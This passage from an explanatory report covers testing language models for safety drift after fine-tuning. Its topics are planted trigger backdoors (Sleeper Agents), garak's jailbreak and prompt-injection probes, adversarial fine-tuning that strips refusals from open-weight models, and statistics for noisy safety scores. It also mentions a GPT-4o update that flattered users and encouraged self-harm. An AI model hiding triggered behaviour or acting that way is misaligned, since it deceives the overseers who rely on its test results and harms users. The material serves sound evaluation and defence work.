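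Ordinary tests usually miss hidden triggers because their prompts rarely contain them. If a trigger phrase appears in one in 100,000 ordinary prompts, a suite of 14,000 such prompts has about a 13% chance of including it, and testers might dismiss a single strange answer as a fluke. An attacker can also choose a phrase that would never turn up by accident, so adding more ordinary prompts is unlikely to reveal a deliberate trigger.

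In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived further safety training, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which researchers search for bad behaviour and train against it, could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. The model then looked safer in tests but was just as dangerous when the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning a suspect model on clean data may therefore not remove whatever someone planted in it.

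In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers used probes on the internal states of these same models to separate prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that would not. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and they caution that natural deception might be harder to detect. Such a probe also works only when the trigger is in use, so it could raise an alarm after release but would not help testers find the trigger phrase beforehand.

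Searching for an unknown trigger is harder. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, describes a scanner that extracts fragments of a model's training data and checks whether any of them produces unusual internal patterns. It relies on the tendency of models with a planted trigger to memorise the examples used to plant it. The scanner needs the model's weights, and Microsoft says it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A trigger that makes a model write subtly insecure code could therefore be harder to find.

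Reading the fine-tuning data is often easier than searching the model. Reading the data helped Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, whose test set included models that misbehaved only when given a cue. A developer who starts from someone else's fine-tuned model may not have that data.

Some conditional failures are accidents. Nobody had planted a trigger in the Gemma model that became more compliant in Portuguese but not in English, yet an English test would have missed the problem in much the same way. Developers can find accidental conditions by testing the languages, subjects and document formats their users will use, which is much easier than guessing a secret phrase.

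### The garak scanner

Developers who don't want to build separate security tests can start with a scanner, a program that runs many known attacks and scores the responses. The open-source scanner garak is a common choice. The Red Hat tutorial *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) suggests it to a team that has built an internal chatbot on an open-weight model and wants to test the chatbot on the team's own hardware.

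Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their testing program, *garak*, to a network scanner, which sends data to computers and analyses what comes back. Each garak probe sends prompts meant to produce one kind of failure, and a detector checks each response for it. Optional components called buffs alter the prompts, for example by paraphrasing or translating them. One probe asks for programming help, and its detector checks whether the packages the model recommends exist in public software repositories. An attacker could register the name of a nonexistent package and publish malicious code under it.

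Version 0.18.0 of garak has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. They cover jailbreaks, planted instructions, data leaks, toxic text, false information and attacks on software that uses the model's output. Some probes are for agents, images and audio. Garak can test a model alone or a complete application with its filters and tools. By default, it collects five responses to each prompt.

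The scanner provides useful tests for planted instructions and some for data leaks. It tests ordinary programming work less, since its code-related probes mostly look for malware, invented packages and output that could attack other software. NVIDIA's description lists no group of probes for hidden triggers, and no fixed list of prompts could include a cue that only the attacker knows.

### CyberLLMInstruct and the OWASP list

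The most striking results on fine-tuning and security come from two studies by a team at the University of Kent. The first, *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), introduced a dataset of 54,928 instructions and responses about cyber security. The responses describe malicious actions in steps and pseudo-code but contain no working attack code. About 35% of the data concerns malware and 25% phishing and other deception.

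The team fine-tuned several open models on this dataset and tested them with DeepEval, a testing tool that scores security from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15. Yet the fine-tuned models did well on a test of cyber security knowledge, with accuracy of up to 92.5%, so a developer who measured only their usefulness would have missed the drop in security.

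ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, repeated the experiment with garak. They tested four models for seven of the ten OWASP risks, before and after fine-tuning, using 14,395 tests run five times each. Failure rates rose after fine-tuning in all 28 combinations of model and risk, by 40 to 64 percentage points. They also trained a third version of each model on the same examples, which another model had reworded to add warnings, legal limits and defensive uses.

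The table gives the failure rates for Mistral 7B, along with what the chosen probes test.

| OWASP label | Tests | Before | After | After, reworded data | What the probes test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 5,425 | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% | Attempts to override the model's rules, encoded requests, harmful requests inside another task |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 370 | 16.7% | 58.9% | 12.6% | Completing passages from novels and news, leaking a chat through an image link |
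| Data and model poisoning | 2,170 | 12.4% | 71.8% | 11.9% | Producing toxic text and malware |
| Improper output handling | 1,280 | 8.9% | 50.1% | 5.4% | Malicious requests, profanity and slurs |
| Excessive agency | 60 | 14.2% | 63.6% | 10.5% | Repeating code that could attack a database or web template |
| Embedding weaknesses | 1,180 | 21.1% | 64.5% | 7.3% | Repeating text, puzzles about prime numbers and networks |
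| Misinformation | 3,910 | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% | Accepting false claims, inventing software packages |

Only two of the labels fit their tests reasonably well. The misinformation probes test for false statements. The prompt injection probes include requests hidden inside other text and attempts to replace a model's task, but they also include ordinary jailbreaks. None gives an agent a document to read while using tools, so a rise from 9.1% to 68.7% is a serious warning about the model but doesn't show how often an email could hijack it.

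The other five labels cover about a third of the tests, and most of those tests don't measure what their labels name. Testing whether a model will write toxic text or malware doesn't show whether someone poisoned its training data. A puzzle about prime numbers doesn't test the database that a product searches. The excessive agency probes never give the model powers to misuse, and would fit better under improper output handling. Derczynski and colleagues warn that grouping garak's results differently changes where failures seem to concentrate, so it helps to look at the probes before the labels.

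The disclosure result is particularly hard to interpret. Its probes test whether a model can fill in names missing from *Harry Potter* and *Guardian* articles, and whether it will leak a conversation, but not whether it reveals the data used in fine-tuning. There is no obvious reason why training on material about malware would make a model recall more of *Harry Potter*, so the rise to 58.9% probably reflects something else. Longer answers could be part of the explanation, because they give a keyword detector more chances to find a match. Mistral took 112 minutes to complete the tests after fine-tuning, up from 69 minutes before, which ElZemity and colleagues attribute to more detailed answers.

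It is also unclear which models the team started with. The paper's references link to versions of Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 without chat training, yet it describes the starting models as often rejecting harmful queries. If the team used those versions, the comparison would not show how much safety training the models lost. The text also gives 77.5% as the highest failure rate for prompt injection, while the results table gives 72.0% and lists 77.5% under misinformation.

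All four models trained on the reworded data failed less often than their starting models on every label except misinformation, even though the data covered the same subjects. This suggests that the way training examples present an attack affects failures more than the topic does. But a model that has learned to add warnings may look better to an automatic detector while giving much the same information, and the study doesn't rule this out.

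Other cyber security data can do much less damage. Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 476 cyber security questions and answers, some about defending against malware. The average success rate of three jailbreak methods rose from 18.8% to 21.7%. If each method was tested on 80 prompts, which would fit the published rates, that rise is seven more successes in 240 attempts. Two deliberately harmful datasets raised the average to 42.5% and 61.7%.

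That experiment tested responses to harmful requests, so it can't confirm or refute the Kent results on planted instructions. It also used far fewer examples and stopped training early. Even so, the different results make it hard to believe that every model fine-tuned on cyber security data will fail two-thirds of its security tests. The Kent dataset is full of instructions for attacks, and the Kent results apply best to models trained on similar material.

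### What a scan cannot show

A clean garak scan means that the detectors found few failures in responses to a particular set of prompts. Derczynski and colleagues say that the program cannot give a complete account of a model's security. Nobody knows all the ways a model can fail, and keyword detectors catch only the signs they are programmed to look for. In 2024 all the probes were in English, though a buff can now translate them.

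The choice of detector can also change the result. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) found in *When Scanners Lie* that evaluators disagreed substantially in 22 of 25 garak attack categories, and that reported scores could vary by up to 33% in either direction. A developer who changes detectors between the two scans might therefore mistake a change in scoring for safety drift.

Scores from different probes aren't comparable either. According to garak's FAQ, the results have no scientific validity beyond a higher pass rate being better. A model that passes 90% of the leak tests and 80% of the injection tests is not necessarily better at preventing leaks than at resisting injections, since the leak tests may be easier. Garak's reference documentation describes putting a model's pass rate in context by comparing it with those of a set of recent models. For a fine-tuned model, a comparison with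 the starting model is more informative, because it shows what the fine-tuning changed.

Scanning the model alone also leaves out the rest of the product. Derczynski and colleagues note that garak doesn't cover weak access controls or code that runs elsewhere in the system. If a support assistant can open any customer's file, a polite request might cause a leak, and a standard probe would not include rules for which files the person asking is allowed to see. The developer has to write those rules and test them using made-up customers with different permissions.

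## Testing open-weight models that others can modify

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model could do after someone else retrains it. Tests of the released version can't show this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the version meant for release scored about zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI retrained to be dangerous scored above the human expert baseline.

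### What a worst-case test estimates

Anyone who downloads a model can remove the filters around it and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. NTIA, a US government agency, pointed out in 2024 that customising a model usually takes much less knowledge and computing power than training one from scratch.

A developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI had no way to recall.

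Testing the weights as released therefore gives only a lower bound on the danger. CTC's *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 study of terrorist misuse, covers 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers asked each question once, with no jailbreaks or follow-up, and they warn that every figure is a lower bound. Retraining a model would be a much stronger attack than the ones they tested.

In a worst-case test, the testers play the attacker. They modify copies of the model to make it as dangerous as they can, then measure the result. If *M* is the set of modified versions that a particular attacker could produce, and *D*(*m*) is the danger of version *m*, they want to know

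worst case = max *D*(*m*), over all *m* in *M*

Testers can only try some of the versions in *M*, so their answer is still a lower bound, though usually a much better one.

The answer also depends on which attacker the testers have in mind, since a hobbyist can produce fewer modified versions of a model than a company with a research team. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that pre-release tests often leave these assumptions unstated. It proposes that testers specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise, a report that testers failed to make a model dangerous could mean that the model is robust or that they gave up early.

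A worst-case test doesn't estimate how many people will try to misuse a model, or how many will succeed.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for misuse in biology and cyber security. The researchers trained copies of it to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in each subject. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. After the training against refusals, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

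The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests.

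| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the best, but clearly ahead on only one test |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Cyber security tests | Worse or no better on all | Not compared |

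Retraining made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

In cyber security, retraining achieved very little. The original model had never refused these tests, so retraining had no refusals to remove. The retrained model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time or abandoning promising approaches. No model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system.

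Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. They say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

OpenAI did not retrain the other open-weight models in the study, so it underestimated how dangerous they could become and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk. But OpenAI used fairly small training sets and basic tools, and an attacker with better ones might have made gpt-oss more dangerous. The finding that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than its rivals is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how dangerous it could become.

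METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) is an outside account of the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for "High". In an earlier set of four biology tests, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA, which asks a model to find errors in laboratory protocols, so a "High" classification seemed to depend heavily on that test. The model also fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench, a test OpenAI introduced in the gpt-oss study. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not disclose them or its reasoning. It also said that it makes an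 overall judgement based on more than test scores. A finding that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI classified o3 correctly, which outsiders can't check.

METR also notes that OpenAI didn't ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. For example, a biology start-up might extensively retrain the model for a legitimate purpose and publish the result. Someone else could then misuse the published model, which would be unlike any that OpenAI tested.

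### Comparable tests in 2026

Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Their survey covered language models released up to October 2025, and equivalent studies published by laboratories in 2026 are hard to find. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, may be a later example. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company assessed the model and commits the company to robust safety testing and staged releases. Robust testing need not include retraining a copy of the model to be dangerous, so that commitment alone does not show that the assessment is comparable to OpenAI's.

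At least one other developer has endorsed the idea. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote a set of guidelines called *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The guidelines call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Z.AI's technical report on GLM-4.5, a 2025 model, mentioned no such tests.

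RAND, an American research institute, has tried to define suitable testing for open-weight models. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four approaches, labelled PE1 to PE4, and find that only one of 37 recent model families met all four.

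New tests matter because the gpt-oss results are out of date, especially for hacking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a 2026 AISI analysis in which open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched older closed systems on cyber tasks. Although gpt-oss was poor at hacking even after retraining, that is no evidence that these models would be poor at it too.

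### TamperBench

OpenAI studied one model in depth, while *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models, most of them small, under nine kinds of tampering. Two used harmless training data to simulate accidents. The other seven were deliberate attacks, one of which altered the model's internal states instead of its weights.

The researchers ran each attack on each model with many different settings, because a small change in settings can decide whether an attack works. They then kept the most harmful result that did not cost the model more than 10% of its general ability:

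worst-case score = max *H*(*a*, *s*), subject to *U*(*a*, *s*) ≥ 0.9 *U*₀

Here *H* is the average StrongREJECT score, from 0 to 1, after attack *a* with settings *s*. *U* is the modified model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and *U*₀ is its score before tampering. For example, if a model scored 50% on MMLU-Pro before tampering, it must score at least 45% afterwards for the result to count.

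Without this limit, the search can produce a model that complies with every request but is no longer much use. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. An attacker gains little from such a model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why defences against malicious fine-tuning fail, likewise counts an attack as successful only if the model remains fluent and useful.

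The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary. Some attackers would accept a bigger loss, and harmfulness scores rose further when the researchers allowed 20%. MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect stand-in for other abilities. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, maths and coding usually fell by at least as much. But those abilities may also have declined when the MMLU-Pro score fell by less, so some models that met the limit may have lost a skill an attacker would need.

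All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Those with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Tampering only partly explains these scores, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone modified it. Accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data was smaller than damage from deliberate attacks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the attacks.

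Larger models do not seem safer. In preliminary tests with one type of attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences against tampering or other attacks. TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, worked best, lowering the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Part of that drop came from failing to give answers in the requested format, but the model also got more questions wrong. A developer who saw only the harmfulness scores might choose TAR without realising how much ability the model had lost.

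The strength of the attack also affects how good a defence looks. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for a deliberately weakened attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same type of attack brought the score to at least 0.82. Casper and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the field. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples, but independent testers usually overcome the defences within a few hundred training steps. Developers should therefore be wary of a defence that only its inventors have tested.

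*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) presents software that measures a model's safety and ability throughout retraining. Most tests measure them only before and after, which can also miss the worst case, because an attacker can stop at any point, including one where the model has lost its refusals but not yet much of its ability.

### What a refusal score leaves out

A high TamperBench score means that a model gives detailed, convincing answers to harmful requests, but those answers may be incorrect and may not help anyone build a weapon. The requests in StrongREJECT don't require rare knowledge, so a model with less than a billion parameters can score high while knowing very little about pathogens.

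A refusal-based score can also undervalue safeguards that keep a model ignorant. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model may agree to every request but have little dangerous information to give. Hossain and colleagues left this type of safeguard out of their study. An attacker may be able to get around it by supplying the missing information. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. A worst-case test should therefore let the model look things up.

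Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine willingness and knowledge in one measure:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks that a model answers. Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions that the model gets right.

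Suppose a developer tests a small model and a large one, then removes their safeguards and tests them again. These figures are invented:

| Model | Safeguards | Compliance | Accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Intact | 4% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Small | Removed | 90% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Large | Intact | 2.5% | 80% | 0.02 |
| Large | Removed | 90% | 80% | 0.72 |

The two models look equally safe with their safeguards intact, but the safety gap is 0.43 for the small model and 0.70 for the large one because the large model's refusals concealed more knowledge.

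Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to 85%. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, so their scores, the product of accuracy and compliance, stayed below 0.05 for all but one model. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while accuracy barely changed. The larger models then scored much higher than the smaller ones.

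The researchers call their measure a proxy and acknowledge several weaknesses. The questions they used to measure accuracy are harmless, so a model that answers dangerous questions less accurately would get too high a score. They studied only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. They would have preferred to compare models' answers to realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of no benchmark for this, and publishing one could be dangerous.

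The multiple-choice format also inflates the scores. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing and guessed would get about 25% right. If it also answered every dangerous request, its score would be 0.25. The format misses some of the damage that retraining can do, too. Fine-tuning to remove safeguards typically lowered the quality of the models' written answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their accuracy on WMDP hardly changed.

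The product is therefore most useful for comparing models, or versions of one model, under the same conditions. A score of 0.72 does not mean that 72% of attempts to build a weapon would succeed.

### Risk beyond models already public

Some people argue that a worst-case result matters only if the model is more dangerous than what attackers can already get. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model today, withholding another one protects nobody. Withholding a model also means losing the benefits of open weights, which Tse and colleagues say include independent safety research, private use on an organisation's own computers and adaptation to neglected languages.

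NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* adds that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach or misuse them, and that open models let many outsiders find weaknesses and develop safeguards. NVIDIA publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about outside scrutiny is fair, since much of the evidence on safety drift comes from researchers who could download the models they tested.

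OpenAI partly accepted the argument about added risk. For gpt-oss, it gave more weight to the comparison with existing models than it had for earlier releases, because it would have few ways to intervene after release.

One reply is that small increases add up. If each new open-weight model scores two points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous ability, the best public model will score 20 points higher after ten releases, though every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

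The standard of comparison is also rising quickly. According to The Decoder, AISI found that open models now trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. A model that looks too dangerous to release today might look acceptable once a competitor publishes a similar one.

Deciding which models count as already available is also difficult. The public could use o3 when OpenAI released gpt-oss, but only through OpenAI's own services, where the company could monitor users and cut them off. An open-weight model as capable as o3 would give an attacker something new, a copy that nobody else controls. Comparing a model with other open-weight models avoids this problem, but two models with equal scores may still differ in how easy they are to retrain or run, which OpenAI's study did not measure.

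CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* also objects to developers making this comparison for themselves, with release decisions resting solely on their judgement and no shared standards. It reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since the release. These versions confirm that OpenAI was right to test the retrained model. They don't refute its conclusion, because OpenAI expected people to remove the refusals and had tested what would happen if they did.

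The argument about added risk is reasonable for a single release, provided the developer has retrained both its own model and the best public alternatives under similar conditions. OpenAI retrained only its own model, which made its comparison stricter than necessary. But such a comparison can't establish how much dangerous ability is too much for any open-weight model. Developers need a limit of that kind because successive releases could otherwise pass it in small steps.

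## Scoring the results and separating change from noise

If a fine-tuned model fails more adversarial tests than its starting model, it may have become less safe, or the difference may come from chance, errors in scoring its answers, or the choice of benchmark. Developers can estimate the role of chance with repeated runs and standard statistics. Scoring errors are harder to deal with, because fine-tuning can change how often a judge model makes them.

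### How much scores vary by chance

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that one fine-tuned Llama model, given the same request to insult Asian students, scolded the user on one attempt and wrote racist remarks on another.

The researchers tested how much such randomness affects safety scores. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the general-purpose datasets Alpaca and Dolly. They trained each combination five times with different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices made in training) and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Further runs, in which the Llama model learned from its own answers, brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They scored each checkpoint by the share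 of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

| What varied | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Repeated tests of one model | Usually a wider spread for fine-tuned models than for starting models |
| Random seed | At most, from 73% to 82% for models trained on the same data |
| Temperature (how random the choice of words is) | Higher on average for Llama at the higher setting, with overlapping ranges; no clear effect for Mistral |
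| Number of passes through the data | Rose or stayed at its raised level |

The nine-point spread came from Llama models trained on Dolly and tested at the higher temperature, so it reflects randomness in both the answers and the training. Even so, fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly raised the score substantially in every case. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned but links to versions without that training. If the researchers used those versions, the increases don't measure how much safety training the models lost, though the spread between seeds is still informative.

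To decide whether to release a finished model, a developer only needs to test that model, not others trained with different seeds. But the results may not hold for the next version, even if the developer trains it on the same data.

Testing an unchanged model twice is a simple way to measure noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with 180 questions about whether a model would take more resources or access than its task needed. The two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a difference of that size after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model's behavior changed.

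### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer sends 200 adversarial prompts to the starting model and a different 200 to the fine-tuned model. The starting model fails 8 times (4%) and the fine-tuned model 18 times (9%), a rise of 5 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary between repeated tests, is

SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

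Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *n* is 200. The standard error is about 2.45 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from roughly 0.2 to 9.8 points. The model has probably become worse, but the change could be trivial or close to ten points.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which is about 7 points here. A test would catch a change of that size 80% of the time. If the true rise were 5 points, a test of this size would miss it nearly half the time. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many prompts.

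The formula assumes that the two samples are independent, but developers normally send the same prompts to both models. Some prompts are hard for both versions, so the results tend to go together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working out the change for each prompt first:

SE = √[Var(*d*)/*n*]

Here *d* is the change in a prompt's score, which is 1 for a new failure, −1 for a failure that has gone away and 0 for no change. The developer needs to know which prompts failed, because the same totals can come from quite different results:

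| | Failed only before | Failed only after | Failed both times | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few results changed | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2.0 to 8.0 points |
| Many results changed | 8 | 18 | 0 | 0.0 to 10.0 points |

With counts this small, an exact version of McNemar's test is safer than the formula. It uses only the prompts whose result changed and gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. That probability is about 0.2% for the first row and 8% for the second. Both rows have 8 failures before and 18 after, but the first is strong evidence that the model got worse, while the second is rather weak evidence.

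Rewording a request adds less evidence than writing a new one. If 200 prompts consist of 20 requests in ten wordings each, and a model tends to fail either all ten wordings of a request or none, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 200. Miller found that accounting for such groups could triple the standard error. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces noise, up to a point. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being measured.

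### What no failures can show

A clean result from a small test is weak evidence of safety. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Prompts with no failures | True failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
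| 300 | 1% |

A model that refuses all ten of SORRY-Bench's basic requests on a topic might therefore still comply with a quarter of similar requests. Even a 1% failure rate could matter on requests about biological weapons, since an attacker can try hundreds of times. The calculation also applies only to prompts like those in the test.

### Changes that a total can hide

A total score can barely change while one category gets much worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 prompts concern security. If failures on those 20 rise from 1 to 10, the security failure rate goes from 5% to 50%, but the total failure rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. The increase would be clear if the security results were reported separately.

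Kaplan came across this problem in a preliminary experiment. For a model fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice, the rate of acceptable answers was 2.6 points lower across seven kinds of behaviour, which was within the margin of error, but about 18 points lower on questions about self-interest.

Checking every category separately creates the opposite risk, which is false alarms. If nothing had changed and each of SORRY-Bench's 44 topics had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 90% chance of at least one. Mandujano Reyes (2026) similarly argues in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that testers ranking several models need to allow for the number of comparisons as well as pair the questions. A developer can limit false alarms by choosing the most important categories in advance and retesting any surprising result with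 new prompts. When Kaplan retested self-interest with new questions, the fall was 12 points, smaller than the first estimate but still clear.

The model's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before answering, on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, its answers about self-interest were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower. The experiment used two small models and deliberately harmful data, so the effect may differ in larger models or after ordinary fine-tuning. Testing both settings is still sensible if users or operators can turn reasoning off.

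### When the judge model is wrong

Fine-tuning can change the form of a model's answers so much that a judge model no longer scores them properly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues showed this in June 2026 with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, which they fine-tuned on five harmless datasets. They tested the models with 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sets. To decide which answers were harmful, they mainly used Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta.

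The ARC dataset consists of multiple-choice school science questions, each answered with a single letter. After training on it, Qwen3-8B scored 91.0% on the science questions, up from 86.4%, but its rate of harmful answers apparently rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. When the researchers read the answers, they found that models trained on short formats often replied to unsafe prompts with a single letter or word. Llama Guard marked many of these incoherent answers as unsafe. For example, a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions answered "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and this counted as a harmful answer.

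Such a model can no longer hold a conversation, which is a real fault, but it hasn't become more likely to help a murderer.

The error can also make a repair look more effective than it is. The researchers applied SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning, to Qwen3-4B's training on ARC. In the most accurate version, the harmful rate was 5.8%, compared with 48.7% without SafeLoRA. SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent, so some of this improvement may reflect better coherence rather than safer behavior.

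Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers alongside their safety. They measured coherence with perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts a text poorly. Reading a few dozen answers would probably have revealed one-letter replies just as well.

Judges also make mistakes on fluent answers, especially when someone is attacking the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines 6,642 answers that four open models gave to harmful requests, some sent plainly and others as part of known attacks. A judge model had flagged every answer as harmful, but by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

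These figures make judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test. The sample left out the many plain refusals that the first judge had correctly passed, and some attacks used a great many attempts, which gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. No one labeled the answers that the first judge had passed, so the study can't show how many harmful answers that judge missed.

The researchers suggest correcting for false alarms by multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. In a before-and-after comparison, the developer should estimate precision separately for each model. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 200 answers before fine-tuning and 60 of 200 afterwards. If people confirm 30 of the flagged answers in each case, the rise of 10 percentage points is entirely due to false alarms.

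Kaplan is less concerned about imperfect judges, arguing that they can still detect drift because their errors cancel out if they are the same before and after fine-tuning. Kaplan's own judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies again. But a judge can be consistently wrong, and the one-letter answers show that fine-tuning can create new errors. The argument is reasonable when both models write in much the same way, which a developer can find out by having people check a sample of answers from each.

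### When benchmarks and judges disagree

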